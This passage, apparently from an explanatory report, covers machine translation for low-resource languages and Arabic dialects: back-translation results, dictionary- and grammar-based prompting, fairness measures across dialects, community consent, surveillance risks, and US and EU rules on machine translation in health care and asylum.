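The faulty text is only the input, and the model still learns to produce a human-written sentence. A simpler method, self-distillation, has the model translate an English sentence into Odia and then trains it to reproduce that translation, including any mistakes.

Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, compared these methods using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They had 1,000 translated pairs and 40,000 unpaired sentences in each language. The table gives chrF++ scores for translation from English, on text similar to the training data and on FLORES.

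| Training | Odia, similar text | Odia, FLORES | Swahili, similar text | Swahili, FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 5.0 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Self-distillation | 0.5 | 1.1 | 32.6 | 35.1 |
| 1,000 pairs | 25.1 | 18.0 | 39.1 | 38.0 |
| Unpaired text, then 1,000 pairs | 34.2 | 20.4 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Back-translation and 1,000 pairs | 45.4 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 45.8 |
| 10,000 pairs | 40.9 | 21.7 | 45.3 | 40.6 |

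Back-translation with 1,000 pairs worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000. Self-distillation, which trained an already weak model on its own output, made translation worse for both languages. After three rounds, 99% of the model's "Odia" output contained no Odia letters, and most of it was English.

A few human translations are still essential. In a version of the experiment where the intermediate translations were chosen partly at random, back-translation scored 19.4 on Odia with no human-translated pairs and 36.2 with 100. Odia scores on FLORES are far lower than those on familiar text, so the method didn't produce a good general translator. Bathla and colleagues report that blind human ratings of Odia and Sanskrit agreed with the automatic scores.

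In the Xhosa experiment by Brinton and colleagues, unpaired text gave one model almost all the benefit of translated pairs when it translated into English. Bathla and colleagues' results qualify that finding. In their tests, training first on unpaired text also worked well for translation into English, but it fell well behind back-translation when the model had to write Odia or Swahili.

Back-translation into a dialect requires genuine dialect text, which web collections lack. *TopXGen* (2025) proposes having an LLM write the missing text on a range of topics and then back-translating it. This removes the shortage but also removes the method's main protection, which is that the model learns to write from text written by speakers. The approach is safest where the LLM already writes the language well.

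Results from a second AlexandriaX task, translating bank customers' questions from one dialect into another, are a reason for caution about synthetic data. The ALEXIS team trained NLLB on human-written pairs, loosely matched questions from different dialects, and synthetic Egyptian and Lebanese text. The system scored 37.55 for translation into Saudi and 33.59 into Moroccan, but 13.53 into Egyptian and 14.68 into Lebanese, below the 13.96 and 17.32 it would have scored by returning the questions unchanged. The test drew on an expanded version of the same question collection, which may have inflated the high scores but would not explain the low ones.

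Alamr and colleagues won that task without any training. They gave a Gemma model up to 32 genuine questions in the target dialect as examples of the dialect's vocabulary and spelling, rather than as translations. This raised the score from 24.69 to 27.95, and prompting the model to weigh several possible versions raised it to 28.40.

For Arabizi, back-translation would be most useful for translating messages into English, since the model could generate Arabizi from real English sentences and learn to translate it back. The generated spelling would probably be too regular, as in Jayossi's converted sentences, so the training data would still need some real Arabizi messages.

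### Dictionaries and grammars in the prompt

Some languages have too little text even for back-translation, but linguists have compiled dictionaries and grammars of them. An LLM can use these when they are included in its prompt. A program looks up each word of the sentence and lists its possible meanings, and the LLM tries to assemble a translation.

In *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax*, Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes (2026) use the English sentence "the just judges pen firm drafts" to explain the main weakness of word lists. Almost every word in it has several meanings. "Just" can mean "fair" or "only", "pen" can be a verb, and "firm" can be a company. Someone with only a dictionary could rearrange the words into "The firm judges just pen drafts" and have no way to tell that it was wrong.

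They therefore added a grammatical analysis of each sentence, identifying, for example, the verb and its subject. They tested this on Beja (north-east Africa), Chintang (Nepal), Chukchi (eastern Siberia), Coptic (Egypt) and Xibe (China), with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 12,000 entries. Adding the analysis produced better translations than using the dictionary alone, and analyses by linguists helped more than automatic ones. This is unsurprising, because the automatic analyser correctly identified a word's role and the word it depends on in 77% of cases for Coptic but only 44% for Chukchi.

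The evidence for giving the model a whole grammar book is less convincing. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports chrF++ scores of 25 to 55 for translation into English from languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang when the prompt contained both dictionary entries and a grammar, and calls these translations almost usable. But *Prompt and circumstance* (2025) cites later work on Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, that traced the improvement to the book's example sentences rather than its explanations. Grammar passages didn't help even when researchers selected relevant ones by hand.

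These findings are compatible, because a model may be unable to apply a general rule about verbs to a new sentence but still able to use the information that a particular word is the verb. For a community with limited time, a good dictionary and a set of translated examples are therefore a better start than a grammar written for machines.

### Recruiting and checking translators

Most of these methods still depend on speakers' work. Bathla and colleagues took their Swahili pairs from MAFAND, a collection of translated news that came out of Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Alexandria's organisers recruited both translators and reviewers in each country. A project's coverage depends on whom it can recruit. Even among Alexandria's 11 dialects with training data, the number of training turns ranges from 14,933 in Palestinian to 2,034 in Tunisian.

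Reviewers matter partly because models reproduce the habits of whoever translated their training data. If one person translates most of a dialect's examples, the model may use that person's spelling and hometown speech as if they were the national standard. To serve a whole country, a project needs contributors from several places and labels showing where each one is from.

### Safeguards for users

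Better models will still make mistakes, so it would help if programs could mark the doubtful parts of a translation. In a third AlexandriaX task, systems received an English sentence with a machine translation into one of five dialects, and had to find and classify the errors. The best system, by Alamr and colleagues, combined GPT-5.5 with a small model trained on Arabic dialects and scored 49.82 out of 100, compared with 24.29 for the baseline.

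That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a trivial program that marked all of every translation as wrong scored 36.87 on practice data. In the team's tests of an earlier version of their system, 51.7% of its warnings were on text that human annotators hadn't marked, and it missed 33.7% of the errors they had marked. Every practice example contained at least one error. In everyday use, many sentences would be correct, so an even larger share of the warnings would probably be false.

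Disagreement between systems is only a rough sign of a translation problem. Ranking by agreement among several models placed a genuine error above a false alarm about 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The absence of a warning on a translated prescription would therefore give a patient little assurance that the translation is correct.

Asking the user is more promising when the program can identify what information is missing. *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* criticises existing systems for giving users little control, and proposes letting them choose the region and level of formality. The Omani experiment suggests that this choice could raise scores by several points. A program could also ask whom the user is addressing, so that it doesn't default to masculine forms, or whether *matar* means airport or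 rain. Too many questions would be tiresome, so it should ask only when the answer would change the translation.

Human review remains the strongest safeguard when a mistake could do serious harm, and an LLM can't fully replace it. Alkhder and colleagues checked their 60 turns and found six that were understandable but sounded as if a foreigner had written them. The LLM they used as a second checker found the errors of meaning and grammar but missed these six. A hospital could use an LLM to catch some obvious mistakes before a bilingual reviewer reads the text.

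## What fair translation would require

The best system in the AlexandriaX competition improved translation into all 13 Arabic dialects, but Mauritanian ended up more points behind Syrian than before. Whether that made translation fairer depends on what speakers are entitled to complain about and how one measures it.

### Service, decisions and respect

The simplest complaint is that some users get worse service. A Moroccan and an American may use the same app, but the Moroccan gets more errors and may also pay more if the provider charges by the token. Test scores measure this kind of unfairness reasonably well, and better training data reduces it.

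A different complaint is about decisions that other people make using a translation. The Palestinian worker whom police arrested over a greeting hadn't asked Facebook to translate it. A system's average quality is a poor guide to whether a particular translation is right, as the Kansas trooper's question in Spanish showed. People affected by such decisions need a way to see the translation and correct it before anyone acts on it.

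Software can also treat a community's speech as defective, as filters do when they delete web pages for unusual spelling. Or it can replace that speech with the standard form, as models do when they write MSA for a user who asked for Egyptian, or Sorani for one who asked for Kurmanji. Educated Egyptians customarily write MSA, so it is a reasonable choice when the user wants a formal letter or hasn't named a variety. That custom doesn't justify using MSA when the user has asked for Egyptian.

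Fairness researchers call poor service a quality-of-service harm, a bad decision about someone an allocative harm, and disrespect for a group's speech a representational harm. The distinction is useful because fixing one harm does not always fix the others. EuroLLM, for example, translated accurately but mostly into MSA, so an Egyptian could reasonably object to the language of its translations despite their accuracy.

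### One result, four verdicts

The table applies four standards of fairness to the AlexandriaX baseline and to the winning system in the open track. The minimum of 30 spBLEU is only an illustration.

| Standard | What it measures | Baseline | Winner | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Syrian score minus Mauritanian score | 19.5 | 22.7 | Less fair |
| Proportional equality | Syrian score divided by Mauritanian score | 3.0 | 2.1 | Fairer |
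| Priority for the worst-off | Lowest score of any dialect | 9.8 | 20.2 | Fairer |
| A minimum for everyone | Dialects scoring at least 30 | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 | Fairer, but Mauritanian still fails |

The difference grew because Syrian gained 13.6 points and Mauritanian gained only 10.4. The ratio fell because Mauritanian started so low that its gain doubled its score, while Syrian's score rose by less than half.

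A system that scored 9.83 in both Syrian and Mauritanian would be perfectly equal by both measures, although it would be worse for Syrians and no better for Mauritanians. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it is a strong reason not to use the difference or the ratio alone.

Judging systems only by the worst-off dialect avoids that problem but ignores almost everyone else. In the limited track, according to the full results from El Mekki and colleagues, Thakaa averaged 30.42 and the runner-up, LahjaMT, averaged 28.30. Thakaa also scored higher in ten of the 13 dialects. But LahjaMT scored 18.00 in Mauritanian and Thakaa 17.67, so judging by the worst-off dialect alone would make LahjaMT the winner by a third of a point.

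Whether a system meets a minimum standard depends heavily on the score chosen. With a minimum of 20 spBLEU, the baseline passes in seven dialects and the winner in all 13, Mauritanian by only 0.18 points. Translation quality does not change abruptly at 20 or 30 spBLEU, so a useful minimum would have to be based on people's judgments of whether they could use the translations.

spBLEU is a weak yardstick for all four comparisons, because each country had its own dialogues and valid spellings lose points, perhaps more of them in Mauritanian than in Syrian.

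Suppose that a second human translator, scored against the first, would get 60 in Syrian and only 40 in Mauritanian. These two numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Dividing each system's score by the human score gives:

| | Syrian | Mauritanian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Winner | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The gap now narrows, so the conclusion that translation became less equal depends on assuming that 20 points mean the same thing in both dialects. There probably is a real gap, since human raters in the earlier Alexandria study also ranked Mauritanian last for authentic dialect with every model they rated. But spBLEU can't establish how large the gap is or whether it is growing. El Mekki and colleagues recommend that future competitions use several reference translations or human judges who know the dialect.

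### Counting speakers or counting languages

A developer who can't improve every language at once has to decide whose improvement counts for more. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure that makes this choice explicit. They first define the utility $u_l$ of a technology in language $l$ as its performance divided by the best possible performance. Where nobody knows the best possible performance, they use the score of the best-performing language. They then give each language a weight, which they call demand:

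$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}, \qquad M_\tau = \sum_l d_l^{(\tau)} \, u_l.$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of speakers, and $M_\tau$ is the overall score, from 0 (nobody benefits) to 1 (the technology is perfect in every language). Each language counts in proportion to its speakers when $\tau = 1$ and equally when $\tau = 0$, and values in between are compromises.

Two hypothetical systems each serve one language with 90 million speakers and another with 10 million. System A has a utility of 0.80 in the larger language and 0.20 in the smaller one. System B has utilities of 0.70 and 0.60.

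| Weighting | Weight of large language | Weight of small language | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By speakers, $\tau = 1$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.74** | 0.69 |
| Compromise, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 | **0.675** |
| Languages equally, $\tau = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.65** |

System A wins when speakers count equally, and System B wins when languages do. The ranking changes at a $\tau$ of about 0.63.

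The choice of $\tau$ changes real priorities in the same way. When Blasi and colleagues weighted languages by number of speakers, the largest possible gains came from languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already have good technology. An intermediate $\tau$ favoured widely spoken but poorly served languages, including Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba, Kurdish and Oromo. Moving further towards equal weights favoured the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

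Researchers' priorities seem to depend more on money than on either principle. Blasi and colleagues found that the wealth of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages also didn't get more citations, so academics have little career incentive to cover more.

The formula has weaknesses as a standard of fairness. Because it is an average, the score can be high even when a language gets nothing. It also counts a rise in utility from 0.1 to 0.2 the same as one from 0.8 to 0.9, though a translation may be useless at both 0.1 and 0.2. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that real usefulness may not rise linearly with performance. They measured machine translation performance with BLEU, so the problems with comparing scores across languages also affect their results.

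For Arabic, the most serious difficulty is deciding what to count. If Arabic counts as a single language and its score comes from MSA, a system that can't translate Algerian at all can appear to work very well for hundreds of millions of people. Blasi and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing Arabic dialects in question answering. Performance differed little between the dialects but was worse on all of them than on MSA. Nobody has equivalent figures for people who write Arabizi, so any weighting by speakers would leave them out.

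### Equal quality or a minimum for each use

Speakers of smaller languages can argue that anything less than equal quality makes them second-class users, especially of services their taxes pay for. A minimum standard could also lead companies to stop improving their translation once they reach it.

Requiring equal scores is a problem because engineers can achieve them by making translation worse for the best-served languages, as the highest sampling temperature did in the Google experiment by Arivazhagan and colleagues. Equal scores are also unnecessary for many purposes. A rough translation is enough for a user who wants the gist of a cousin's message, but the same translation quality would be dangerous on a medicine bottle.

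A minimum standard for each use can be demanding if it is based on what people would otherwise get. For discharge instructions, the natural comparison is a professional translator. By that standard, the machine translation in the Seattle hospital study would pass in Spanish and fail badly in Somali. A hospital following this rule would use software for Spanish and pay people to translate into Somali, so that speakers of both languages receive similar care.

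That suggests an answer to the disagreement, at least for public services. Residents have an equal claim to reliable information, however the service produces it. Software quality matters because it determines how much human help each language needs. For a chat app, the case for requiring a minimum translation quality is weaker, because a bad translation there is usually better than none. Developers should still tell users which languages and dialects the app handles poorly.

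### Wider coverage and community consent

Blasi and colleagues calculate "demand" from a language's number of speakers, or at $\tau = 0$ from its existence alone, which assumes that speakers want the technology. Some communities dispute that assumption. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), the linguist Steven Bird argues that technologists tend to treat Indigenous languages as data for the taking, and that they should instead work with communities on what those communities want.

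Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows that a community can build technology without giving up its data. It collected recordings from Māori speakers and used them to develop speech recognition, while keeping control of the recordings. Its licence requires that the benefits of using them return to Māori. The broadcaster wants this control partly because governments and schools once suppressed the language, and outside companies could now sell it back to its speakers.

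Supporters of wider coverage reply that waiting for consent would leave most languages without machine translation. Meta's 1,600-language system relies heavily on Bible translations because little other text exists for many of those languages, and few companies would negotiate with 1,600 communities. A refusal by community leaders could also deny translation to speakers who had no part in the decision, such as a migrant who needs to understand a hospital letter.

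It is also unclear who could consent on behalf of a large dialect's speakers. A Māori organisation can plausibly speak for a community with shared institutions, but the 40 million speakers of Moroccan Arabic have no such body, and a government that claimed the role might not represent them. For dialects like this, consent from individuals is more realistic. The Egyptians who donated messages to the BOLT collection chose what to share, and people who translate for a collection know what they are contributing. People whose forum comments end up in Common Crawl have no such choice or knowledge.

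The case for community control is strongest where a language has few speakers, because a single company's output could outweigh what the speakers write. Wider coverage can do harm when nobody asks speakers to check it, as in the Wikipedia editions full of uncorrected machine translation. But community control doesn't provide data by itself, so it works best with funding for speakers to collect, translate and review text on their own terms.

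### Better translation as a means of surveillance

People can use translation of a dialect to help its speakers or to monitor them. The largest well-documented collection of Arabizi exists because DARPA wanted to translate and search informal messages. A Tunisian activist might reasonably prefer that software keep misreading Tunisian Arabic. Some users already change their spelling to avoid automatic moderation.

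Others argue that bad translation is the greater danger, because authorities that want to monitor people will use whatever tools they have. The police who arrested the Palestinian worker already had access to his post, and a correct translation would have spared him several hours of questioning. A dialect that machines translate badly also offers little protection against a determined government, which can hire people who speak it.

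However, translation software is cheaper than hired readers. A police force with a hundred Arabic speakers has to choose whose messages to read, but with a good translation model it could read everyone's. Better translation therefore makes people less likely to be misunderstood but more likely to have their messages read. It probably protects more people than it exposes in countries where courts limit access to private messages, but the opposite may be true where the government can read anything and punishes dissent.

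Withholding dialect data is unlikely to be a good defence in either case, because general LLMs have already learned a good deal of Egyptian and Levantine, and states can commission their own collections, as the United States did. Limits on who may collect and search messages address the danger more directly. Translation that runs on the user's own phone would also help, since the text wouldn't have to pass through a company's servers. But models small enough for a phone lose the most quality in languages with little data, so the speakers with the worst translation would give up the most quality for this privacy.

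### Supporting Arabizi or Arabic script

Some Arabic speakers, including many who use Arabizi, fear that it weakens their Arabic. On that view, companies should spend their money on dialects written in Arabic script and help people type them. There is also a practical argument for this, since one set of translated Egyptian sentences in Arabic script can serve everyone who writes Egyptian that way, while Arabizi needs examples of many spellings that differ by country.

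The case for supporting Arabizi is that people already write it, and a program that can't read it leaves them without a usable translation but doesn't change how they write. Declining use in Egypt is no reason to neglect Algerians, who keep writing it. Relatives abroad who never learned Arabic script may have no other way to write to their family.

Treating reading and writing separately removes much of the conflict. A program can accept *7abibi* as input without encouraging anyone to write it, and it can show the message in Arabic script next to the translation for those who prefer that. Writing Arabizi is riskier because a model that always produces the same spelling could spread one country's conventions, or its own, to people who use different ones. It makes sense for a program to read both scripts by default and write Arabizi only when the user asks for it.

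Limited budgets still require a choice about which data to collect. Collecting real Arabizi messages and converting each one into Arabic script, as BOLT did, costs more per message but helps both people who write Arabizi and people who write in Arabic script. Because little real Arabizi is available, even a few thousand such messages from Algeria or Morocco would probably add more than the same number of new Egyptian Arabic sentences in Arabic script.

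### US law on translation in health care

In the United States, 28.5 million people aged five and over had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Their clearest legal protection against bad machine translation is in health care. It comes from a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money.

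The text, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of these is enough to require review, so discharge instructions almost certainly need it, while a reminder of an appointment time may not. Language help must also be free, accurate and timely. Where the rule requires interpreting for a conversation, the provider must offer a qualified interpreter, so handing the patient a phone with a translation app isn't enough.

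The rule sets no maximum error rate and applies equally to every language, so it is simple to follow but expensive where the software is already good. It also doesn't mention dialects. A qualified translator could approve an accurate text in Modern Standard Arabic that a Moroccan patient with little schooling can't follow, though the patient could argue that this isn't "meaningful access".

In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services said in a June 2026 notice that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin. Some states have added their own disclosure and review requirements, according to Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*.

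### Weaker federal rules elsewhere

Outside health care, federal policy has moved in the other direction. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language and revoked a 2000 order that told agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The Department of Justice's 14 July memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), encourages agencies to consider offering services only in English where the law allows. Where agencies do translate, it encourages "responsible use" of AI and machine translation to save money, without defining that term or requiring human review. The department also suspended LEP.gov, its website on language access, and promised new guidance within 180 days.

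The memo argues that language is distinct from national origin, so an English-only service would violate the civil rights ban on national-origin discrimination only if officials intended to exclude people of a particular origin. It cites several court decisions in support, but acknowledges that officials can use language as a cover for such discrimination and cites courts that saw a closer connection between language and national origin. Advocates at the National Health Law Program, in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, stress that the order and memo apply only to federal agencies. State health departments and other bodies that receive federal funds keep their existing duties.

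Those duties have since become harder to enforce. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by recipients of federal funds, and agencies' regulations had also covered disparate impact, meaning policies that unintentionally harm one group more than others. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations in December 2025, followed by the Department of Transportation (2026) in June and HHS in July 2026.

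A 2001 Supreme Court decision prevents individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so they had depended on agencies to act. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that people with such complaints now have effectively no recourse under Title VI. This matters for machine translation because bad translations are rarely intended to discriminate. A city office that used the same software for every language, with good results in Spanish and terrible ones in Somali, would be a typical case of disparate impact.

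The July change applies only to Title VI, so the health-care rule still requires hospitals to have people review important machine translations. No equivalent rule protects asylum seekers. Constitutional rights and immigration law still apply to their cases, but the memo encourages the federal agencies that decide those cases to use AI translation.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes many systems as high-risk if authorities use them in migration, asylum, law enforcement or the administration of justice. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also tell the authority using the system how well it works for specific groups of people. For a translation system, that could mean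 reporting separate results for each dialect instead of one figure for "Arabic".

None of these duties applies yet to systems in those areas. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

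Even after December 2027, the duties may not cover much translation. The Act exempts a system that performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, and its introductory text gives the translation of initial documents as an example. The exemption makes sense for a program that helps an official sort letters. It is harder to justify when the official treats any difference between a machine-translated statement and an interview as a sign of lying, because the translation then becomes part of the evidence.

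The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the law firm Paul Weiss reports. The guidelines could settle this question by treating translation as preparatory only if a person who reads the original language checks any passage that counts against the applicant. In the Pashto case, the refusal reportedly depended on one word, "we", which such a check would have covered.
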